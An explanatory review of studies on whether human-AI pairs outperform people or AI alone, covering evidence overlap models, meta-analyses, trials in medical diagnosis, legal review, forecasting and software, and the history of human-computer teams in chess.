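| 45% | Never | a below 1.55 | a above 1.55 |
| 67% | a below 0.68 | a from 0.68 to 1.10 | a above 1.10 |
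| 85% | a below 1 | Never | a above 1 |

Amin and colleagues call the first outcome impairment, because using the AI makes the person perform worse. They call the second synergy and the third automation. When the person already has less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak AI helps. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm, and synergy occurs only in a narrow range where the AI is strong enough to help the person but not so strong that the person adds nothing. In this example, that range disappears when the overlap exceeds 75 per cent.

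Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if machines improve but people do not get better at using them. They argue that λ stays about the same from one generation of AI to the next, as long as each draws on the same kinds of source. A better AI therefore has more new evidence, but also more of the evidence the person already has. Eventually the person does more harm by counting that shared evidence twice than good by adding what the AI lacks.

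This argument fails for a person who combines evidence perfectly. Such a person would count the shared clues once and give the rest their proper weight. They could also ignore their own evidence, so extra information would never make their estimate worse and the AI alone could never beat them. But their advantage may be tiny. With an overlap of 45 per cent and a = 2, the squared error is 0.3625 for the person who double-counts, 0.3333 for the AI alone and 0.3315 for the perfect combiner. The perfect combiner therefore reduces the AI's error by only about half of 1 per cent, which might not pay for the person's time.

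The formulas also imply that even an ordinary person who double-counts will improve on the AI, however good it becomes, if it never has access to more than half of that person's evidence. A doctor who learns mostly from examining and talking to patients might be in this position, at least until the AI can watch and listen too. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know, which would reduce the overlap.

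### Relying on an AI of unknown quality

To combine their own forecasts with an AI's in the best possible way, a person has to know how reliable the AI is, but that can change as companies replace their models and people use them for new tasks. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a forecaster who knows how good their own forecasts are and how these relate to the AI's, but knows only the minimum degree to which the AI's forecasts track the truth. The forecaster wants a rule that improves on their own forecasts in every case consistent with what they know.

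Such a rule always exists if the person's errors and the AI's are negatively correlated. When the person forecasts too high, the AI tends to forecast too low, so moving a little towards the AI's forecast cancels some of the error. More exactly, the person takes the part of the AI's forecast that they couldn't have predicted from their own and adds a small multiple of it to their forecast.

If the person's and the AI's errors are positively correlated, a safe rule exists only when the AI is good enough and the person unreliable enough to outweigh the errors they share. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation, because the reason for consulting the AI is increasingly that the person is unreliable. Someone who knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth would not have this problem and could benefit from almost any new information.

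Byun and Wilder found a positive correlation between the errors of people and language models on both of their datasets. It was 0.963 for GPT-5 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 for GPT-5-mini on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. The first number may exaggerate how similarly people and GPT-5 reason. If two forecasters both give an event a 50 per cent chance, both are 50 points too low when it happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors match perfectly even if they reasoned in different ways.

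Asking the models to think differently from people helped only a little. Just one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset made the correlation negative. Telling the models to take a contrarian view of the social science experiments gave a correlation of −0.338. With that prompt, combining the forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6 per cent compared with people's own recalibrated forecasts, while the ordinary prompt reduced it by about 3 per cent.

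Byun and Wilder compare the pair with the person alone, so their guarantee is about augmentation, and a pair could meet it while doing worse than the AI alone. In the social science data, GPT-5-mini's forecasts were much less accurate than people's, so the small gain there doesn't show that people can improve on a strong machine.

### Questions without an answer key

All of these results concern fixed questions with known answers. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that researchers can therefore detect synergy only once they know who was right. A doctor deciding whether to overrule an AI can't look up h and f for today's patient, and past figures may not hold after the AI's next update. Synergy is also relative, so two poor diagnosticians can achieve it and still be poor together. It also leaves out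 the time needed to gain the extra accuracy, although a slow partner can hold up a whole project.

Many decisions have no correct answer until someone chooses a goal. For example, a lawyer's client may have to choose between suing a supplier and keeping the relationship. An AI can predict the result of each choice, but its predictions don't settle which result the client should want.

It is easy to misjudge how much a person's private knowledge adds to an AI's work. Suppose a client mentions over lunch that she would accept late payment, and her lawyer tells the AI, which then drafts a better contract. If a researcher gives the AI the same information when testing it alone, the comparison leaves out the lawyer's contribution. If the researcher withholds it, the pair looks better, but partly because the AI alone lacked that information.

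Dialogue can also produce an answer that neither party had at the start. The table of rescued and spoiled answers leaves out this case, and Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their limit. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people and AIs answering questions together. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. Choosing the best AI on the team for each question, with perfect hindsight, would have got about three-quarters right. The teams got 81.7 per cent. Some of their right answers must therefore have come from the people or from the exchange, and 7.7 per cent of the final answers differed from those of both AIs. Even highly confident people kept their original answer only 38.1 per cent of the time, often revising it with material from an AI. But these AIs got nearly half of the questions wrong, so people had far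 more to correct than they would with a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time.

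## What have experiments on human-AI pairs found?

On average, human-AI pairs have achieved augmentation, meaning they did better than people alone, but not synergy, which would mean doing better than both people alone and AI alone. This average covers hundreds of experiments, most of which used AI that is now out of date.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, few of which involved generative AI. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the pair, and together the experiments gave 370 comparisons.

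One experimenter might count correct diagnoses and another the error in a house price, so the reviewers converted every result to standard deviations, as they did again in 2026. The measure is called Hedges' g:

g = J × (pair's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation

Suppose people average 60 marks alone and 68 with an AI, and the standard deviation is 12.5 marks. The difference of 8 marks is 0.64 standard deviations. J, the correction for small experiments, is about 0.99 with 50 people in each group and about 0.90 with five. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average pair outscores about 74 per cent of people working alone.

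The review's estimate for augmentation was 0.64, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74. For synergy, which compares the pair with whichever party did better alone, the estimate was −0.23. The result depended heavily on the task and on whether the human or the AI was stronger.

| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
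| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Two tasks from one research group show how much it matters whether the person or the AI is more accurate. People had to spot fake hotel reviews in one and identify birds in photographs in the other. The group used the same interface and participant pool for both, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each. On hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the pair scored 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. On birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the pair scored 90 per cent, which was better than either alone.

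If the errors were independent, people judging hotel reviews had to be about 2.2 times as likely to overrule the AI's wrong answers as its right ones to beat it. For birds, a ratio above 0.63 was enough, so people could beat the AI even if they were somewhat less likely to overrule its wrong answers than its right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another advantage, that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

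The positive figure for creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could easily be zero. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a later study of advertising with a contrary result. Business professors compared advertisements for beauty products made by human experts, by experts with AI editing their work, and by AI alone. The AI's advertisements did best and raised click rates by 19 per cent, while AI editing made the experts' work less effective. Nobody tested experts editing the AI's drafts.

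In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average synergy in those three was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87.

The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers almost entirely different studies, found even lower synergy, at −0.35. The interval, from −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps the earlier one, so the difference doesn't show that pairs are getting worse. Leaving out eight unusual experiments raised the estimate to −0.20. Pairs that divided the work did better on both augmentation and synergy, but the reviewers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat this result as an idea to test in future experiments.

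### Feedback and conversation

Most people in the earlier experiments had little chance to learn how good their AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers covered by the 2024 review. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with that feedback.

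| Condition | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Berger and colleagues estimated the difference between feedback and no feedback at 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Among studies with explanations, the difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. They think explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, because no study in the review varied feedback while holding everything else constant. The most encouraging figure also comes from only 24 comparisons.

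In three studies with data on each decision, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals. But people who copy the AI every time only match its performance, which brings synergy up to zero. To do better than the AI alone, they also have to learn where it is weak. That is harder outside the laboratory, where feedback is often late or unreliable. For example, a patient may recover even though the doctor misdiagnosed the illness.

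Conversation with an AI may help people more than feedback does. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 11,008 answers by 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and then worked with one of two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's small Llama 3.1 model. Alone, people got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and the pair was more accurate than GPT-4o alone. Working with Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 points, even though Llama alone was less accurate than the average person.

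People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't only copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but couldn't reply to it. Those pairs did better than people alone when the AI was right, but worse on every question it got wrong.

Skill at working with AI was partly separate from skill at answering the questions. The correlation between them was 0.64 at most, and the best collaborators were good at working out what the AI knew. This is the best recent evidence for synergy, but GPT-4o got 29 per cent of the questions wrong, which left its partners a lot to correct.

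### Medical diagnosis

Medicine has the most trials that compare the doctor alone, the AI alone and the two together. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early one that set the pattern, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases in 2024. The median score was 74 per cent for doctors with ordinary reference sources and 76 per cent for those who also had OpenAI's GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

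Two years later, doctors benefited more from a better model but were still much less accurate than the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, worked on difficult kidney cases and could name up to three diagnoses for each. Doctors without AI included the right one 37.2 per cent of the time. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 after giving their own answer did so 57.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 alone did so 77.1 per cent of the time.

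The doctors' main problem was that they trusted GPT-5 too little. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but they corrected only 85 of these. A wrong suggestion from GPT-5 led them to drop a correct diagnosis only once. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that doctors' ability to recognise a correct suggestion may now limit the pair's performance more than the quality of the model does.

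Skin specialists made both kinds of mistake. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI that ran on Meta's Llama 4 and cited medical sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The paper's counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so it would have done better alone than the physicians did with its help.

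By the same counts, physicians lost more correct answers than they gained by holding out against the AI. In 48 decisions, the physician started out right and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31. In 171, the physician started out wrong and the AI was right, and the physician still ended up wrong in 61. To beat the AI, physicians had to be about 3.6 times as likely to hold out against its wrong answers as against its right ones, but they were only 1.8 times as likely.

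Physicians were more willing to accept an AI's advice, good or bad, when they thought a citation supported it. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer 77 per cent of the time with apparent support and 34 per cent without. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases when the AI's answer had apparent support and in 23 of 25 when it didn't. The physicians judged the support themselves, so Chanda and colleagues can't say how much of the difference was due to the citations alone.

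Doctors came closer to the AI's score when their conversation with it was more structured. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians used a custom version of GPT that compared their diagnosis with its own and commented on where the two disagreed. Clinicians scored 75 per cent with traditional tools, 82 per cent if they gave their opinion first and 85 per cent if the AI did. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, although the trial was too small to establish that it was better than the pairs. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a wider review, of 52 studies in health care, which also found that teams did better than both the person alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

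Some trials leave out the comparison with the AI alone. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, had 76 physicians diagnose five cases each. Those with only internet search got 28.0 per cent right, and those who also had RaDaR, a model trained on rare diseases, got 49.4 per cent. This is a large augmentation effect, but the trial had no arm in which RaDaR worked alone. RaDaR also made physicians more confident in their mistakes, with 66 per cent of those who used it reporting high confidence when they were wrong, compared with 27 per cent of the others.

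An "AI alone" score can also include human work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a GPT-4o-based assistant that listened while 13 family doctors interviewed simulated patients. Over 260 consultations, the doctors' three guesses included the right diagnosis 62.3 per cent of the time without the assistant and 74.6 per cent with it. The pair's accuracy did not differ significantly from the assistant's own. But the assistant heard only what patients said in reply to the doctor, so its score depended on the doctor's questions. An employee of the company that makes the assistant co-wrote the paper.

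In the other trials, doctors and the AI worked from the same tidy written cases, so the doctors didn't have to do much of their usual work. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians experienced. So the AI's lead is probably smaller in a clinic than on written cases, at least for the models in those studies.

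### Law

In one experiment on legal review, people working with an AI stronger than they were may have done slightly better than the AI alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied Los Angeles cases in which a company that has bought someone's unpaid debt sues to collect it. If the person never responds, the company can win by default, but a court must first check that the company's papers meet the legal requirements. Court staff have about four minutes per case. In a sample of 92 cases that the researchers drew from requests for judgment, the court had let through six with defects that should have stopped them.

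Researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then had each review 12 cases with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Averaged over seven legal requirements, students alone were right 88.4 per cent of the time, the assistant alone 92.7 per cent and students with the assistant 93.7 per cent. The pair beat the assistant alone by one to three percentage points on six requirements and trailed it by two on the seventh. None of the pair's leads over the assistant was statistically significant, but its gain over unaided students was. Students with the assistant also took about a quarter less time than those without it.

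The assistant quoted its evidence word for word from the case file and linked to the page. Case files averaged about 55 pages, but with the link a student could check in seconds that page 2 of the complaint gave 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment. Citations are harder for a skin specialist to check, because an article can be genuine and relevant without supporting the diagnosis. This may explain why citations worked better in the legal trial.

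Other legal comparisons have tested lawyers and AI systems only separately. Kahn reports that the evaluation company Vals AI scored lawyers, who could use digital search tools, at 69 per cent on legal research, ChatGPT at 74 per cent and three specialised tools at 76 to 78 per cent.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is useful for these experiments because the answers become known only later, so neither the person nor the AI can have memorised them. In an earlier experiment, *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave people either a good AI assistant or one designed to be overconfident. Both assistants improved people's forecasts, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), although the experiment could not show why.

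*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot that also measured the AI alone. Groups of three discussed questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and each member then gave a forecast. Some groups could consult one of four models, from Llama 3.1 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Ming scored forecasts by their squared error, multiplied by 100, so lower scores are better. An 80 per cent forecast scores 4 if the event happens and 64 if it doesn't, while a 50 per cent forecast always scores 25.

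| Forecasters | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone | 4 | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 |

Ming emphasises the nine people who reasoned with the AI and did better than any of the models, the best of which scored 4.6. But the 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6 overall, little better than people without it and far worse than the models. Another nine, who used AI to check their own guesses, would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time.

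The three styles are weak evidence for how people should work. Ming sorted people into them afterwards, and nine people could come from as few as three groups. Those who supposedly adopted the AI's answers had almost twice its error, so they must have changed many of those answers. Ming describes the study as preliminary and plans a larger one.

Combining separate forecasts by formula has worked better than letting people decide how far to trust the AI. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than market prices on a set of questions from busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone. If the prices mostly reflect human judgement, this is synergy between an AI and a crowd. The result fits the point in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a weaker forecaster with different errors can improve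 a group's forecast more than a stronger one that repeats what the group already knows.

People may soon be the weaker party in forecasting too. The AIA system equalled human superforecasters on another test, ForecastBench, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had reached parity with them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores were collected once, in July 2024, from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The comparison didn't include human teams or superforecasters who use AI.

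### Software

The best-known software trial found that AI slowed people down. METR let experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. A later update (METR, 2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI between February and June 2025, with an interval of 2 to 39 per cent. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) stresses that the developers believed AI had sped them up.

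METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks and the new ones took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6 per cent overall and by 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected it to help a lot.

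METR considers even these results unreliable, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks because they might have to do them without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to tell how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured.

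Asking developers how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. The results could differ because the survey asked about value rather than speed, and asked different people. But METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

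Neither METR trial tested AI working alone, so neither can test for synergy. *CentaurEval* (2025) did, using programming problems meant to need both a person and an AI. The best model alone solved only about 4 per cent of them, even with ten attempts at each. People working with AI did far better and often solved problems that neither could solve alone. About half of the participants adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed. The study shows that some problems need both a person and an AI, but not that such problems are common. Its main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

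### When the machine is the stronger party

In most of these trials the AI alone did better than the people it was helping, so a useful measure is how much of that gap people close by working with it. At 100 per cent the pair does as well as the AI alone, and anything higher is synergy.

| Task | AI's lead over people (points) | People's gain from using the AI (points) | Share of the lead recovered |
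|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Complex cases, GPT-4 | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 | 40 | 20 | 51% |
| Skin questions, Llama 4 | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| Diagnosis with the AI's opinion first | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Default judgments, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 5 | 123% |

Suppose AI help always closes two-thirds of the gap between doctors' accuracy and the AI's. If doctors alone are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI alone 85 per cent, the pair is right 80 per cent of the time. If a new model reaches 97 per cent, the pair reaches 88. The AI now adds 18 points to the doctors' accuracy instead of 10, but the pair is 9 points behind the AI alone, up from 5. A hospital that compares only doctors with and without AI would see the improvement but miss that the pair is falling further behind the AI.

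The share recovered could rise. Training or a better interface might help doctors recognise more of GPT-5's correct suggestions, which would bring their performance closer to the model's. But a doctor who follows a better AI more often also contributes less, and one who recovers 100 per cent could simply be copying it.

The law students may have improved on the assistant's accuracy, since together they made about a seventh fewer errors than the assistant alone. The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 requests of this kind a year, so a gain of one percentage point, if it is real, would prevent about 300 wrong decisions a year on each requirement. If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time, cutting its errors by a seventh would prevent only about 43. The court would still have to pay people to check every case, because nobody knows in advance which ones the AI got wrong. The students'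 reviews took three-quarters as long as working without AI.

A court might reasonably use those checks when a mistake means that someone loses part of their wages. The checks will be harder to justify where errors do little harm. None of these trials used a model as strong as the GPT-6 agents that carried out Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review, so the machine's lead on such tasks is probably already larger than the table shows.

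## What happened to human-computer teams in chess?

Chess players have been testing human-computer teams since the 1990s. In May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. A year later he played with a computer's help in a new format he called Advanced Chess. He hoped that combining human strategy with machine calculation would produce better games than anyone had played before.

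Kasparov played the first Advanced Chess match in León, Spain, in June 1998, against Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and used the chess program Fritz 5. In two of the six games, they could also consult a database of past games. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov remarked that in Advanced Chess the game was over once someone had a winning position, presumably because a player with a computer rarely blunders an advantage away. León held more of these events until 2002, but every player was a grandmaster with a computer. Without computers competing alone, the results couldn't show whether the grandmasters added anything.

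### Two amateurs and three computers

In freestyle chess, entrants could play by themselves, let a program choose every move, or combine people and programs however they liked. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments, the PAL/CSS events, with prizes totaling €132,000. Two American amateurs running three computers won the first tournament, which grandmasters with computers had also entered.

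Kasparov concluded that the method had mattered more than the strength of the player or the machine. The amateurs knew how to make their programs look deeply into the right positions. He argued that weak players with machines and a good method could beat a strong computer, or strong players who used their machines badly.

One tournament is thin support for a general rule, but there is some other evidence. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) cites a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that found no correspondence between players' results in ordinary tournaments and the same players' results in freestyle. That is good news for people who are not experts, but a good method may not need a person for long, because a program can also run three engines, compare their choices and spend more time where they disagree.

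Shoresh and Loewenstein write that centaurs consistently won the eight events, but the second went to an entry listed under the name Hydra, the strongest chess supercomputer of the time. Vasik Rajlich, who won two others, had written Rybka, one of the leading engines, so he may have had a better program than his rivals as well as a better method.

### Did the teams play better moves?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used the engine Stockfish 4 to judge 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events and 849 by computers playing other computers in the same years. Each performance covered at least 100 moves. He ranked them on three measures:

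- Move-matching is the percentage of moves that were the same as Stockfish's first choice.
- Raw error is the average amount a move lost compared with Stockfish's choice, in units of roughly one pawn.
- Scaled error counts a loss for less when one side is already well ahead, because players make larger errors in such positions.

If the teams and the computers were equally good, each group would take about 25 of the top 50 places. The freestyle entries took 42 on move-matching, but slightly fewer than 25 on both measures of error.

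These results can all be true at once. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on 60 moves out of 100 and loses 0.3 of a pawn on each of the others, for an average error of 0.12. Another matches on only 55 but loses 0.2 on each of the others, for an average of 0.09. The first player matches Stockfish more often, but the second has a lower average error. Average error is arguably the better guide to strength, since a second-best move may lose almost nothing.

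The computers' lead on error came from one set of matches between engines, run by a group called CEGT. Those matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle events allowed 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move. Some of the engines' advantage may therefore have come from extra thinking time.

Regan's first version of the study, in 2010, had a more serious problem. He judged the moves with Rybka 3, and many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so a high match rate might only have meant that related programs agreed. He repeated the work with Stockfish because in 2008 it existed only as an ancestor called Glaurung. The teams still led on move-matching. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had, but Regan argues that it could still detect differences in the overall quality of play.

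The study is consistent with a small advantage for teams up to 2008, but it doesn't establish one. Some freestyle entries may have been programs playing alone, which would blur the comparison, and a count of the best 50 performances doesn't show how well the average team played. A direct result from the same period also favors teams. In 2005 Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, played three games against Hydra over many months, winning two and drawing the third.

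Any advantage human-computer teams had over engines did not last. In May 2017 Kasparov was still confident that a computer with the right operator could beat the best machines. That same month an engine won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-computer team came third.

### A title and a clerical error

Human-computer teams have lasted longest in correspondence chess. Players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, lets them use engines. Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship, played between 2020 and 2022, with two more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he admits that one of his wins came from a clerical error. By comparison, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses.

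Edwards explains how, only a few years earlier, a person could still beat an opponent who had an engine. In one game he reached a position analysed in a well-known opening book. The book and the engines both recommended castling, because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that Black could then block the position and draw. He moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win, though the winning plan was too long for the engines to calculate. In a 2017 game he prepared a new twelfth move that seemed at first to lose a piece, checked it with a computer and beat the Russian correspondence champion. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position a month after that game ended and missed the move.

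In these games Edwards told the machine where to look, and the machine checked what he had found. He thinks neural-network engines have almost eliminated that opportunity, and that the main hope left is slow manoeuvring in blocked positions. He tried this in the championship final against Sergey Osipov. It took him 37 moves to get Osipov to push one pawn one square. The next step would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

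Much of the decline appears earlier in the federation's tables than in Edwards's account. The figures below come from ICCF's *World Championship 18 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*.

| Final | Winner's wins | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 18th (2003–05) | 8 of 14 | – |
| 24th (2009–12) | 6 of 16 | 101 of 136 (74%) |
| 29th (2015–18) | 3 of 16 | 123 of 136 (90%) |

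Three of the 35 decisive games in the 24th World Correspondence Chess Championship final were defaults. By 2018, before the engines that Edwards blames appeared, nine in ten games were already draws. Ten players shared the title in the 33rd final, which finished in 2025. In one candidates' group for the 37th championship, ICCF's *WCCC37CT03*, the top three players each had one win and 13 draws.

### What can a draw show?

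So many draws show that hardly anyone can now find an advantage large enough to win, but the people may still be contributing. Both sides have a person and an engine, so if each person improved the engine's play by the same amount, the improvements would cancel out. No engines enter alone for comparison, so the results can't show whether there is synergy.

There is also a limit to how well chess can be played. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a team that plays slightly better than an engine will still mostly draw with it. If a skilled operator won 2 per cent of games and an unskilled one won 1 per cent, the skilled operator would gain one extra win every 100 games. That is about one every six finals, or one in almost twenty years at three years a final.

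A lower-level tournament is more revealing, because the players differed so much. In a preliminary group that began in June 2024, ICCF's *9th Webchess Open Tournament prel 31*, the top six players had ratings from 1938 to 2410. Under the standard rating formula, the lowest-rated of them should expect this share of the points against the highest-rated:

1/(1 + 10^(472/400)) = 0.06

All 15 games among the six were draws, so each player took half the points. The skill behind the higher ratings no longer made a visible difference. The six also tied on the usual tie-breaks, and the event's rules then favour the player with the lowest rating. A seventh player, rated 1525, lost all six games, perhaps because they didn't use an engine or didn't reply in time. One group of seven is a small sample, but it suggests that an engine and some care are enough for a draw.

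### Can a weaker partner still help?

Shoresh and Loewenstein approached the question by simulating the human player. They built teams that paired Maia, a program that had learned only from human games and imitated a strong club player, with Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. The team played any move the two agreed on, and when they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a point.

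In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by a strong engine with a shallow search | 48% |
| Team managed by a strong engine at its best setting | 50% |
| Team managed by a program trained on the team's results | 54% |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that simulates the rest of the game | 80% |

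All four managers achieved synergy. Choosing at random did not, and gave a score between Maia's and Leela's.

The strong engine would have scored 94 per cent if it had chosen its own moves, yet it was a worse manager than a program that nobody had taught the rules of chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge". The engine picks the move that would be best if a strong player continued the game, but Maia and Leela have to continue it. The trained manager was given only the position, not the two proposed moves, and learned which partner tended to do better in similar positions. This fits Kasparov's view that a good operator needs to know the machines more than the game, although the trained manager did learn some chess, such as giving more attention to pieces under attack.

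The researchers then kept Maia the same and paired it with stronger and stronger versions of Leela. Both the engine and the trained manager still achieved synergy at the first step up, but neither did at the next two. The oracle still did much better than Leela alone, though it rarely chose Maia's move. Maia could help in a few important positions, but no realistic manager could tell which ones. Any person deciding whether to overrule a machine that is nearly always right faces the same difficulty.

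The oracle's score probably exaggerates how much Maia could contribute. The oracle had exact information about how the opponent would reply, so it would gain something from choosing between almost any two players who sometimes disagreed. The experiment also included no real people. Maia only imitates a person playing quickly, and it can't spend a week on a pawn structure as Edwards did.

Simple advice about when to trust the human partner didn't work either. Tests in the early 1980s found that machines were better at tactics and people at positional play, particularly pawn structures. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for similar differences between Maia and Leela but found only small ones. A simple weighted score based on such features chose the same partner every time. The managers in these experiments were programs, so even the job of choosing which partner to trust may not stay with people.

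### Beyond the board

People still play and watch chess, although a phone can now beat the best players. In 2025 FIDE, the international federation, held a knockout for leading players in Goa, and Chess Mail reports that 151 people, including 18 grandmasters, entered one section of the World Seniors championship. A contest between people can be attractive even when a computer could find better moves.

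A machine can do without a human partner more easily in chess than in most fields. The rules are exact, both sides see the whole position and nobody disputes the result, so a program such as Leela can learn from huge numbers of games against itself. In correspondence chess, the person also has no private information about the position. By contrast, the lawyer whose client mentioned late payment over lunch had information the machine lacked, and nobody can test a contract by replaying it a million times.

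Other features of chess help the human partner. The 29th correspondence final gave players 50 days for every ten moves, so the person's slowness did not put the team at a disadvantage. Few companies could wait that long for someone to approve a machine's work. Because so many games end in draws, the person's small mistakes don't show up in the results, and neither do small improvements. Both would affect the results in work where draws didn't mask them.

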